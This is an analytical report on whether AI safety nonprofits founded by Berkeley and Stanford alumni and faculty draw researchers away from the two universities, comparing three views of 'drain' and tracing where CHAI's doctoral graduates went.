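# Do AI safety spinouts drain Berkeley and Stanford of faculty and students?

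## The spinouts, the university groups and three meanings of "drain"

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. The University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, both in the San Francisco Bay Area, trained several of the field's best-known researchers. Since about 2021, some of them have founded organizations, mostly nonprofits, that test AI models, study how the models work inside, or train newcomers to the field. In this report, a safety spinout is an organization that works mainly on AI safety and whose founders are former students, or current or former faculty, of Berkeley or Stanford.

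Some people fear that these organizations take researchers who would otherwise teach and supervise at the two universities. The usual word for this is "drain", which should mean only a loss of faculty or students that would not have happened without the spinouts. If a researcher leaves Berkeley for a spinout but would otherwise have left for Google, the spinout has not caused a drain. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what a person would have done, or who would have held a post, without the spinouts.

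### The groups at the two universities

Berkeley's best-known safety group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several colleagues founded in 2016. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that it aims to steer AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems. By this standard, designers should be able to prove that a system will work even in situations they did not expect. CHAI is part of the much larger Berkeley AI Research Lab, and gifts from independent donors fund it. CHAI's students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023.

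CHAI's *Our People* lists 20 current doctoral students, at least eleven of them with Russell as an adviser. The total is probably too high, because parts of the directory are years out of date (one entry still describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming). Seven of the 20 students began in 2019 or 2020, so some have likely finished by now. The faculty list also includes professors at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, so CHAI is partly a network, and not everyone it lists is at Berkeley.

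Jacob Steinhardt, an associate professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences, leads the other Berkeley group most relevant to this question. He works on keeping models reliable on data unlike their training data, on specifying goals that a system cannot satisfy by cheating, and on human oversight of systems too large for one person to inspect. He earned his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from another AI safety nonprofit, describes him as running the Berkeley group and the spinout Transluce at the same time.

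Stanford's safety work is mainly at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the San Francisco nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety. The Stanford center's *Our People* names three co-directors: Clark Barrett, a research professor of computer science, and Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer, both of the aeronautics and astronautics department. With 18 affiliated faculty and 33 doctoral candidates, the center looks bigger than CHAI, but "safety" there often means the safety of vehicles and robots. Four of the doctoral candidates work on navigation for the Moon, and only one lists AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) as a topic. Kochenderfer's laboratory designs decision-making systems for air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and automated driving, according to *Mykel Kochenderfer*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

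A second Stanford body, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, covers AI alongside other possible catastrophes. Faculty and students launched it in May 2020. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes a summer research program for undergraduates, speaker events and a class on preventing human extinction. The initiative had received over $1.5 million from the funder Open Philanthropy by June 2022. It still exists, and *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), announced a day of talks for April 3, 2026. The initiative offers little doctoral training, so it has few advisers or doctoral students to lose.

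The spinouts mostly study language models and other general-purpose AI. If they recruit people who already do that work, the two Berkeley groups are at greater risk of losing people than the Stanford center, regardless of roster size. Stanford also has researchers who do this work, including Liang, but many of them work outside groups with "safety" in their names.

### The spinouts

The table lists the organizations with a traceable link to Berkeley or Stanford. Headcounts are hard to find, and a dash marks each missing one.

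| Organization | Founders and their tie | Since | Legal form | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks (Berkeley doctoral student, 2018–2022), with Oliver Zhang | 2022 | Nonprofit | – |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave (Berkeley doctoral student, 2017–2023), with Karl Berzins | 2022 | Nonprofit | At least 13 in leadership and operations |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley professor, Stanford doctorate), with Sarah Schwettmann | 2024 | Nonprofit | 20 (September 2026) |
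| Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano (Berkeley doctorate) | 2021 | Nonprofit | – |
| METR | Began as a team within the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | Nonprofit | – |
| MATS | Began as a program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 2021 | Nonprofit | – |
| Virtue AI | Dawn Song (Berkeley professor), Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo (Stanford professors), with Bo Li | 2024 | Company | – |

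The first four rows clearly fit the definition. The Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, and its terms of use (2025) give its status as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. FAR.AI is a research institute whose founder is a CHAI graduate, and Russell's 2023 report mentioned it as that graduate's new destination. Transluce builds software that uses AI to examine other AI systems. The Alignment Research Center looks for ways to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does.

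METR and MATS are spinouts in a looser sense. METR, which measures what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, was called ARC Evals when it was part of the Alignment Research Center. Its founder, Beth Barnes, studied at Cambridge, and her link to Berkeley is a 2017 internship at CHAI. METR therefore counts only because it came out of the Alignment Research Center. MATS runs a fellowship in which mentors train people in safety research for some months, outside any degree. Its mentors include working academics. MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, for instance, offers fellows regular meetings with the two founders of Transluce. MATS grew from a Stanford initiative, which is a weaker tie than if a Stanford professor had resigned to start it.

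Virtue AI, which sells security and safety tools for AI systems, is the only company in the table and the only entry with several professors among its founders. All three of its Berkeley and Stanford founders still appear on their universities' safety rosters, Song as a CHAI affiliate and Guestrin and Koyejo at the Stanford center, so founding the company did not remove them from the faculty. The rosters do not show how much time it took from their students.

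A few other organizations nearly qualify as AI safety spinouts. Owain Evans leads a safety group in the city of Berkeley, but he took his doctorate at MIT and worked at Oxford, so his group is not a spinout of the university. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley mathematics graduate and part-time CHAI researcher, spends most of his time as chief executive of Encultured AI, and another Berkeley graduate, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, heads Hortus AI. The table leaves out both companies because CHAI does not describe their business as AI safety.

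All of these organizations are small compared with AI companies, but not compared with a university research group. EQL Tech's *People Operations Manager* (2026), a recruiter's advertisement from September, put Transluce at 20 employees, with more than 40 expected within a year. The twenty or so new hires would equal the number of doctoral students CHAI lists. Counting them all as lost academics would be a mistake, because Transluce also recruits from outside universities. In an appeal for donations, it described its technical staff as ranging from former start-up founders to Google DeepMind scientists and mathematics olympiad medalists, and its head of governance came from the US government.

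The Center for AI Safety is growing in a similar way. Its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced a new president from Elon Musk's AI company xAI and a Washington institute led by a retired naval officer. None of the five appointees it named came from a university post, judging by the careers it listed. Any spinout also has some jobs with no academic counterpart. FAR.AI's staff directory, *Team*, includes a head of finance, a talent partner and a chief growth officer.

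### Why the large AI companies need a separate count

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also hire safety researchers, several of them from CHAI. These are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic could also count as a spinout under a broad definition, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a Stanford degree. But it trains and sells frontier models, and it is so much larger than anything in the table that the answer would depend on whether the definition of "spinout" included it.

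Spinouts and frontier labs want the same people. Transluce told prospective donors that it regularly competes with top AI labs for talent and wins. That claim comes from a fundraising pitch and may be exaggerated, but to the extent that it is true, some of the people at Transluce would otherwise be at a frontier lab, and the universities would have lost them anyway.

The work differs too. Transluce's founders argued in their launch letter that companies building AI cannot be the main judges of its safety, since their commercial interests conflict with that role. They promised to release their tools openly for others to check. A researcher who moves to such a nonprofit may keep publishing and collaborating much as an academic would, which is less certain at a company with trade secrets to protect. Most published writing on an AI "brain drain" concerns the large companies, and a figure for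 Google or Meta is weak evidence about a nonprofit with 20 employees.

### From doctorate to professorship

Applicants to American doctoral programs in computer science apply to a department, but an offer depends heavily on whether a professor wants to advise them, because that professor will supervise the research and often pay for it out of grants. In her CHAI biography, Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley, asks applicants who want to work with her to mention her name. When a professor is away or too busy to take on students, the department has fewer places to offer, even if its budget has not changed.

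The degree usually takes five to six years. CHAI lists a first and last year for thirteen former doctoral students, and the gap between them ranges from four to seven years, with a median of five. Many graduates who want an academic career then take a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job under a senior professor. Karthika Mohan spent four years in one at CHAI before becoming an assistant professor at Oregon State University, and Erdem Bıyık spent about one year before moving to the University of Southern California. Others skip this stage. Jaime Fernández Fisac went from Berkeley to the self-driving car company Waymo and then to a professorship at Princeton, so leaving the university does not rule out a return to academia.

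The last step is the search for a tenure-track post, a professorship that can become permanent, or tenured. A department advertises, reads applications from all over the world, interviews a handful of people and hires one or two. The new assistant professor can normally supervise doctoral students and starts taking them almost at once. The university decides whether to grant tenure about six years later.

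Someone who started a doctorate in 2017 and became a professor on a normal schedule would see their first doctoral student graduate around 2030. The spinouts in the table date from 2021 or later, so any effect they have on the supply of future professors has mostly not had time to reach the students those professors would train.

### What people mean by "drain"

People use the word for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

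One claim is that professors leave Berkeley and Stanford. This is the easiest to check, since a professor either holds a university post or doesn't. But some professors keep their post while working for an outside employer, either on what universities call industrial leave or by dividing their week between a campus and a company. Steinhardt and the Virtue AI founders all fall somewhere between leaving and working only for the university. Counting them as departures would overstate the loss, but ignoring their outside work could understate it.

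Another claim is that graduates of the two universities do not become professors anywhere. Gleave and Hendrycks are the obvious examples, since both went from a Berkeley doctorate to running a nonprofit. Neither left a vacant post at Berkeley. Their choice counts as a drain only if each wanted an academic career and a department would have hired him. Even then, academia lost less, perhaps very little, if a candidate of similar quality took the professorship he might have held.

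The remaining claim is that the universities can train fewer new students. This can happen when a professor leaves, though the department may hire a replacement. It can also happen when a professor stays but takes a second job and admits fewer students. Suppose an adviser takes one new student a year and each stays for five and a half years. The group settles at five or six people. If the adviser then stops admitting students, the group shrinks by only about one person a year, so its size looks normal for the first year or two. New admissions are therefore a better early sign of the loss than total enrollment. Universities can also miss out on students who never apply, or who take a job at a spinout before they finish. Lawrence Chan has worked at METR since January 2023 while pursuing a Berkeley doctorate.

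American departments seldom hire their own new doctorates, so a student who trains at Berkeley and becomes a professor will usually do so elsewhere. The same pattern appears outside AI safety. *Stefan Wager*, the web page of a Stanford research group in another field, lists recent doctoral students and postdocs who have taken professorships at Toronto, Miami, Columbia and New York University. When a Berkeley graduate chooses a spinout over an academic career, then, the faculty that misses out on a professor is usually another university's.

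Berkeley and Stanford hire each other's graduates, so together they have more at stake in their graduates' choices than either has alone. Russell and Steinhardt earned their doctorates at Stanford and teach at Berkeley, as does Serina Chang, a more recent Stanford graduate. Dorsa Sadigh earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and joined the Stanford faculty. Graduates also sometimes return to their own university after some years elsewhere. Song earned her doctorate at Berkeley, taught at Carnegie Mellon from 2002 to 2007, and then returned to Berkeley.

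## Three views of the matter and where they disagree

People who write about researchers leaving universities for AI jobs disagree about how much harm it does and who is to blame. On what can be called the compounding view, a university loses far more than one person with each departure, because a professor who leaves would have trained the next cohorts of researchers. On the small-loss view, universities lose little when a safety researcher goes, since professorships are scarce and some of the work could not happen on a campus. On the frontier-lab view, the drain is real but the large AI companies cause it, and the spinouts keep people in public-interest research who would otherwise have joined one of those companies.

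A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone can consistently think that a professor's move to Meta does compounding damage and that Transluce does none.

### The compounding view

Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer science professor, expressed the compounding view to the technology news site The Information in July 2026. Zhang (2026), in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US professors leave en masse for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants"), summarized The Information's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Gonzalez said that departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that most people underestimate the knock-on effects. He would like academics to spend time in industry, learn things they could not learn on campus, and bring them back to the classroom, but he doubts that this cycle will last. He expects most colleagues who joined AI companies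 on academic leave to stay there. He said that if he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university and do research with poorly equipped graduate students.

The number of researchers lost when a professor leaves depends largely on whether the department fills the post. An adviser who takes one new doctoral student a year for thirty years trains about thirty researchers. If two of them become professors and do the same, they train another sixty, so an early departure could remove roughly ninety researchers over two academic generations if the department never fills the post. If it hires someone after two years who takes students at the same rate, the university trains about two fewer students. Two future professors per adviser is also a generous figure. Where the number of professorships stays constant, each professor has on average one successor, however many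 students they train.

The replacement would have to work on the same subject, though, which makes the argument stronger for AI safety than for computer science in general. A department that loses a safety researcher may hire someone who studies robotics or databases. Its doctoral enrollment recovers, but it may have nobody left to supervise a safety thesis. One commenter in an online discussion about doctorates in AI safety worried that many of the academics willing to supervise such students were leaving for industry. The commenter was unsure how many safety doctorates universities could produce each year this decade, but thought that nothing else could train good researchers in large numbers soon, and considered fellowships such as MATS impressive but tiny.

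Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that if top researchers keep moving to companies with closed models, the West will be less able to compete with China's open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Zhang gave the example of Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model that a Stanford doctoral student developed under Sanmi Koyejo, who joined Meta in July 2026.

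The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* makes a similar case about software. Spark and Ray, two widely used open-source systems for spreading computation across many machines, came out of Berkeley laboratories that planned five years ahead. The foundation argues that AI academics now leave for industry before they can finish projects on that scale, though the study it relies on most, by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, covers departures only up to 2018. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, told The Information in June 2026 that open research "needs to survive" for reasons that include defending democracy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much computing power or data they use to train their models.

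These arguments about openness mainly concern what researchers publish, and only indirectly whom they teach. They are much weaker against a nonprofit that releases its tools and papers than against a company that keeps them secret.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas are more concerned with who will understand AI well enough to govern it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), an essay for the law and national security site Lawfare, they say friends and colleagues have left academic posts at both universities. They call the resulting concentration of expertise the "Silicon Tower". People inside the companies use models months ahead of any the public can try. OpenAI says its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labor. Academics who have never worked with such systems will find it hard to judge what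 they can do, and Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build.

The worry has also spread beyond computer science. In September 2026, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, spoke about losing faculty to frontier labs, according to *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026). She said the labs attract faculty with data, the prospect of a lucrative stock-market listing, and compute, the processing power needed to train and study AI models. Two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, will be away from Stanford this year.

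Gonzalez, Chayes, Soule, Chandar and Frazier were talking about frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the commenter on safety doctorates wrote of "industry". None of them accused a safety nonprofit of taking faculty.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* comes closest to accusing AI safety spinouts of draining Berkeley and Stanford, but it criticizes the quality of the research and does not accuse the nonprofits of hiring away professors. Transformer is an AI publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the nonprofit safety work the article describes. According to the article, safety research increasingly happens at AI companies, or at nonprofits that have more resources than universities and can move faster. It argues that the people doing this work have become insular. They train and fund one another,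 many share homes and friends, and they often skip peer review, so their ideas get too little criticism from outsiders.

The compounding argument could still apply to a spinout. Students are no better off losing their adviser to a charity than to a company. Berkeley has only two groups that work mainly on the safety of general-purpose AI, so losing the head of either would matter more than losing one professor from a large department usually does. The closest case so far is Steinhardt, who has kept his Berkeley group, so any loss would be in his time and the number of students he admits.

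### The small-loss view

The simplest reason to expect a small loss is that more people want to be professors than universities can hire. A department that might have hired Gleave or Hendrycks can offer the post to the next person on its list. Sternlicht (2025) interviewed engineering professors and department chairs at four universities for the Fortune article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* and found them divided over whether there was a brain drain. Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins said that its new data science and AI institute, which plans to hire more than 100 tenure-track faculty, had received hundreds of applications for professorships. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, described a star student who dropped out of the doctoral program for a job at ByteDance. Hoffman was relaxed about it and said that if students can already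 get the job they want, "there's no reason to force them to keep going".

Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern was less relaxed. He was trying to recruit a promising researcher whom Google was also courting, and Google had arranged for the candidate to meet its chief executive and one of its founders. "How are we going to compete with that?" he asked. His experience is compatible with Dahbura's, because a department can have hundreds of applicants and still lose the one it most wanted, and having many applicants does not guarantee a good second choice. None of the four universities was Berkeley or Stanford, and the competing employers were companies.

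Student numbers look healthy too. "Academia is not hurting for students," Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who is about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer. The Information's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students*, by Andrew Zucker, reports that prospective students were filling her inbox well before the December deadline. But a full incoming class is only partly reassuring, since some students may leave quickly for a corporate AI job, and Saphra now has to judge how likely each applicant is to stay.

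The founders' reasons for leaving mostly concern what they could not do at a university. Pour's show notes for the podcast interview *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave* describe FAR.AI's niche as work "too resource-intensive for academia but not ready for commercialisation". Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers, and Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science is "not structured to support that".

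This is true, but FAR.AI does not train frontier models either, so the useful comparison is between the experiments a nonprofit of its size can run and those a Berkeley research group can run. The difference could be large, since a nonprofit can hire full-time engineers and a professor mostly works with students, but it is much smaller than the difference between either of them and Google.

Some safety work needs access that only the companies can give. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* lists several kinds of such work. One is testing a company's models for the specific dangers named in its safety policy. Another is building models with deliberate flaws so that researchers can try out ways to catch or fix them. A third is finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. The Berkeley professor Anca Dragan seems to have reasoned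 similarly. When she joined Google DeepMind, she made clear that she wanted the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to ifanr's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) ("AI has sped up science and is hollowing out universities"). But these are reasons to join a company rather than a nonprofit, which has to ask for access much as a professor does.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models. But some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

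Other people leave because universities are slow. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing" papers. Such a person would presumably see even less point in taking on a doctoral student who will graduate in five or six years. Timing is one of the deeper disagreements between the compounding and small-loss views, though people rarely argue about it directly. The students a departing professor would have trained in the 2030s matter much more if the important safety problems will still be open then.

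Slow publication is a weaker reason to leave. Academics in machine learning post their papers online before any conference accepts them, and Gleave himself said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference starts.

Finally, those who think the loss is small argue that the spinouts give something back, such as MATS's mentoring and Transluce's open tools. If professors and students use these, the universities recover some of what they lose.

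### Should people entering AI safety do a doctorate?

At least one spinout founder has publicly urged people to go to university. Gleave (2024) argued in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that many newcomers to the field undervalue the degree. The opinions are his, but Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan wrote the first draft from conversations with him, as he explains in the copy on his site.

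Gleave thinks that AI safety is badly short of research leads, the people who come up with research directions and guide others in pursuing them. Someone who wants to become one can do a doctorate, work on other people's projects at an organization, or do independent research, and his impression was that too many were choosing the last two. The main advantage of a doctorate is the mentor. Testing an idea can easily take six months, he points out, but an experienced adviser can often tell right away whether it is promising. He thinks the degree has a better track record than most alternatives and "should be the default for most people", though he does not claim that it suits everyone.

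The obvious drawback of a doctorate is that it takes about five years, and some people in the field doubt that they have that long before AI transforms the world. Gleave replied that someone with a ten-year horizon would still have about five years to work as a research lead. One reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, suggested that a doctorate might plausibly triple the quality of a person's research. If so, someone with ten years available would do the equivalent of fifteen ordinary years of research after the degree, compared with ten without it. Someone with only six years would have one year left after the degree, equivalent to three ordinary years, and would do better to start work at once. The two choices are equal at seven and a half years.

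That calculation is too harsh because it treats the research done during the doctorate as worthless. Another reader pointed out that doctoral students spend most of their time on research, so a student writing a thesis on AI safety gives up much less than one who studies something unrelated to build skills. The threefold figure is only a guess.

Readers also disagreed about whether universities would remain the main place where safety researchers train. One was willing to bet that AI companies would train many more of them than academia. Others said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates and give them at least some mentoring. One person had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree but warned against generalizing from such an unusual case. A skeptic who knew Google and DeepMind through friends doubted that companies like these were a natural place to turn beginners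 into researchers.

Gleave's advice would bring the universities more doctoral students, probably motivated ones, but not necessarily more professors. He recommends the degree as training for leading research, which graduates can do as easily at a nonprofit as at a university, and he chose a nonprofit himself. His argument also depends on good mentors, so his advice gets harder to follow if advisers leave or stop taking students.

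### The frontier-lab view

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, blame the technology companies. They wrote in Nature that academia "is already losing out" to an industry in which Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The related essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on Schneier's website, advises "universities and mission-driven labs" to stay out of a pay race with the industry, which puts organizations with a public mission on the same side as universities. It is debatable whether that category includes every spinout, but a nonprofit like FAR.AI would seem to fit.

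*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a paper on AI researchers' careers from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, supports the same view. It attributes the growth in moves from academia to industry to young researchers who join established firms. But nonprofits with twenty or thirty employees would barely show up in national figures, so the finding is better evidence about who causes the overall drain than about what happens to two small research groups at Berkeley.

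Supporters of this view also think the universities lose less when someone joins a nonprofit than when they join a company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's publication review was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who commented mostly on how a paper would look and seldom on its merits. Researchers who expect such a review may not start a project that could embarrass the company. Transformer describes safety nonprofits as a "third path" for people who want neither those constraints nor the slowness of a university. Transluce's launch letter also argued for independence from the companies.

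The view assumes that the people at spinouts would otherwise be at frontier labs. For some of them this is plausible. Gleave interned at DeepMind before he founded FAR.AI, according to SCAI's *Adam GLEAVE* (2025), so he had at least some connection to a frontier lab. Others came from frontier labs, including Hilton, who spent about five years at OpenAI, and METR's founder and several of its researchers. A spinout that hires someone from OpenAI has not taken that person from a campus.

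The claim is much weaker for people who would never have worked at a frontier lab. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to take a job at one, arguing that the labs' main product is research that brings dangerous AI closer. Many people drawn to AI safety probably share some of that feeling. If a new Berkeley graduate who shares it didn't join a spinout, they might take a postdoc and then a professorship. So spinouts may compete with universities mainly for the people who object most strongly to the labs.

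Suppose a spinout hires ten new graduates from Berkeley and Stanford. If seven would otherwise have joined a frontier lab, one a different nonprofit and two a university, then academia has lost at most two people to the spinout, and fewer if someone equally good filled either academic post. If five would have stayed in academia, the frontier-lab view is wrong about roughly half the hires. Nobody has published these proportions for the spinouts, so people mostly argue from the cases they know.

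Founding a spinout also doesn't always keep people out of the frontier labs. Zhang reported that two of Virtue AI's founders, Koyejo and the University of Illinois's Bo Li, joined Meta in July 2026. Virtue AI is a business, so its example may not apply to the nonprofits. Still, a professor can take time away from university work for a spinout and later leave the university for a frontier lab.

Public-interest research also does less for a university when researchers don't publish in academic venues, and even an open, well-intentioned organization can then contribute little to what students learn on campus. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave him three kinds of reasons for not publishing in these venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to.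 Transformer reports complaints from academics who study language processing that newcomers trained in the safety community sometimes rediscover existing methods.

### Five questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence on five questions would help to settle it.

1. Where did the doctoral graduates go? If most of the safety graduates who left academia went to frontier labs, the spinouts cannot explain much of the loss. If a large share went to spinouts, the compounding view has a case against them that its holders have not yet made.

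2. Who hired the professors who left? Gonzalez and Chayes have companies in mind. A single safety professor who resigned from Berkeley or Stanford to work full time at a nonprofit would be significant, because the groups are so small. Professors who do both jobs are harder to count.

3. Would the graduates have become professors? On the small-loss view, most would not have, either because they did not want to or because there were too few posts. The compounding view needs a fair number of them to have been both willing and likely to get hired. It also matters whether the people hired in their place would have supervised work on safety.

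4. Does a shortage of compute limit safety research on campus? If it does, some of the people who left gave up little by leaving, and the universities lost work they could not have hosted. But compute is easy to blame, and the real obstacle might be a lack of engineers, or of access to the companies' models. A university could fix some of these problems more easily than others.

5. Does what comes back make up for what leaves? The spinouts can offer universities tools, money, mentors and sometimes returning researchers. None of these is a direct substitute for an adviser who meets a student every week for five years, so the answer depends partly on how much weight one gives to doctoral training compared with research output.

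## Where the doctoral graduates went

CHAI's public records account for 18 former doctoral students. Five hold university posts, five work at safety nonprofits, six work at frontier labs and two work at other companies. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for any other safety group at Berkeley or Stanford, so the argument relies too heavily on these 18 people. This small sample suggests that CHAI's graduates leave academia about as often as other new AI PhDs, and differ mainly in that some of those who leave join nonprofits.

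### CHAI's former students

The alumni section of CHAI's directory lists fifteen former doctoral students. By their job titles, three are professors, five work at safety nonprofits, five at frontier labs and two at other companies.

At least three more people belong in the count. Scott Emmons earned a Berkeley doctorate under Stuart Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, but the directory lists him under affiliates. Russell also named Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad among those who graduated in the year to April 2023. Bajcsy had taken a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, and Rashidinejad had taken a postdoc at Berkeley. The table adds these three and gives everyone's latest known employer.

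| Finished | University | Safety nonprofit | Frontier lab | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Sadigh (Stanford), Fisac (Princeton) | – | – | – |
| 2020–2021 | Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Gates (FAR.AI) | Shah (Google DeepMind) | Kurutach (Cruise), Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| 2022–2023 | Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon), Rashidinejad (Berkeley postdoc) | Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Gleave (FAR.AI) | Dennis (Google DeepMind), Milli (Meta) | – |
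| 2024 | – | – | Watkins (OpenAI), Toyer (OpenAI) | – |
| No date given | – | Filan (MATS), Chan (METR) | Emmons (Google DeepMind) | – |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Few of the five people at nonprofits are examples of a spinout hiring a new graduate away from an academic career. Gleave and Hendrycks founded the organizations they run. Vael Gates, who studied computational cognitive science, planned to start a postdoc at Stanford in the fall of 2021 and later became head of community at FAR.AI. Daniel Filan is a research manager at MATS, and Lawrence Chan tests language models at METR. CHAI still describes both Filan and Chan as doctoral students, so they may have left without a degree or may have finished since. If either left early, Berkeley lost a student, and some university may have lost a future professor.

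Of the five, only Gates seems to have gone from a university job to a spinout. But the university job was temporary, and a head of community's work has no close equivalent on a faculty.

The six people at frontier labs include at least two on safety teams. Rohin Shah works on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. Toyer finished in 2024 and could have looked for a job at a spinout. Shah did not have that option, because the oldest spinout was founded in 2021, after CHAI had announced that he was finishing his doctorate and had accepted the DeepMind post.

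Timing also matters for the rest of the table, because a spinout could not have attracted anyone before it existed. Eight of the 18 graduates have a finishing date of 2022 or later. Four of them are at frontier labs, two are at nonprofit spinouts they started themselves, and two were last known to be in academia. So in the years when graduates could choose between spinouts and frontier labs, twice as many ended up at the labs.

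Of the four graduates Russell named for 2022–23, Bajcsy went to a professorship, Rashidinejad to a postdoc, Michael Dennis to DeepMind and Gleave to FAR.AI. Bajcsy's professorship shows that the academic route did not close when the spinouts opened, even though all the professors on CHAI's alumni list had finished by 2020. Russell's account is the most trustworthy part of the record because he wrote it at the time, but it may still be incomplete. CHAI gives 2022 as the last year for Hendrycks and for Smitha Milli, and Russell named neither, perhaps because they had finished before May.

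The professors' research topics are probably a bigger worry for AI safety than their number, because not all of them could supervise a thesis on the subjects the spinouts study. Dorsa Sadigh and Jaime Fernández Fisac work mainly on robots. Sadigh designs algorithms for safe interaction between robots and people, and Fisac's research at Berkeley included keeping robots from colliding with things. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, at MIT, is the only professor on CHAI's alumni list whose doctoral work was mainly on AI alignment.

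However, the professors have already begun to send people back to Berkeley. Erdem Bıyık earned his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford in 2022, then became a postdoc at Berkeley's CHAI. Julian Yocum worked with Hadfield-Menell as a student at MIT and started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024. So what the compounding view describes does happen in AI safety, but two cases are too few to show how often.

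### How far to trust the list

Some of the directory's entries are out of date, which could affect the count. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is still listed at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director, is listed both as managing director of Eleos AI Research and as an OpenAI employee. Neither is among the 18, but if any of the 18 are also listed at a frontier lab they have since left, the true number at frontier labs is lower than six.

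A bigger problem is that seven of the students counted as current began in 2019 or 2020, and most of them have probably graduated. If all seven finished and none took a university job, academia would have 5 of 25 graduates, or 20%. If all seven took one, it would have 12 of 25, or 48%. The true share could be well below or above the 28% in the table, although 48% seems unlikely to me given where the 2024 graduates went.

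Lists of current students can also include people who have paused their studies. *Danqi Chen*, a list of the members of Chen's research group at Princeton, describes one doctoral student as on leave at Anthropic. It also shows that Tianyu Gao and Mengzhou Xia, who both graduated in 2025, work at Meta and OpenAI but are incoming assistant professors at UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. A count based only on current employers would wrongly treat them as losses to frontier labs. CHAI's records show no future faculty post for Toyer or Olivia Watkins, who both went to OpenAI, but a job title alone cannot rule one out.

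Finally, the numbers are tiny. One person changing jobs moves any share in the table by five or six percentage points.

### First jobs and later jobs

National surveys record where graduates go straight after the doctorate, whereas CHAI's directory mostly gives their latest job. The difference matters because several people changed sector. The next table leaves out Filan and Chan, who may not have graduated, and shows both counts for the other sixteen.

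| Sector | First job | Latest known job |
|---|---|---|
| University | 7 | 5 |
| Safety nonprofit | 2 | 3 |
| Frontier lab | 5 | 6 |
| Other company | 2 | 2 |

Some of the first jobs are guesses. Gates and Thomas Krendl Gilbert had postdocs lined up when CHAI wrote their entries, and both are counted as having taken them. Emmons and Watkins are counted by their present jobs, though either may have had another job first.

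Three graduates who started out in academia have left it, all from postdocs. Gates went to FAR.AI, Gilbert to Hortus AI and Milli to Meta, so one of the three joined a spinout. Fisac moved from Waymo to Princeton. None of the four who became professors appears to have left. The departures in this group therefore came between the doctorate and a permanent post, when people are on short contracts and have to look for another job anyway.

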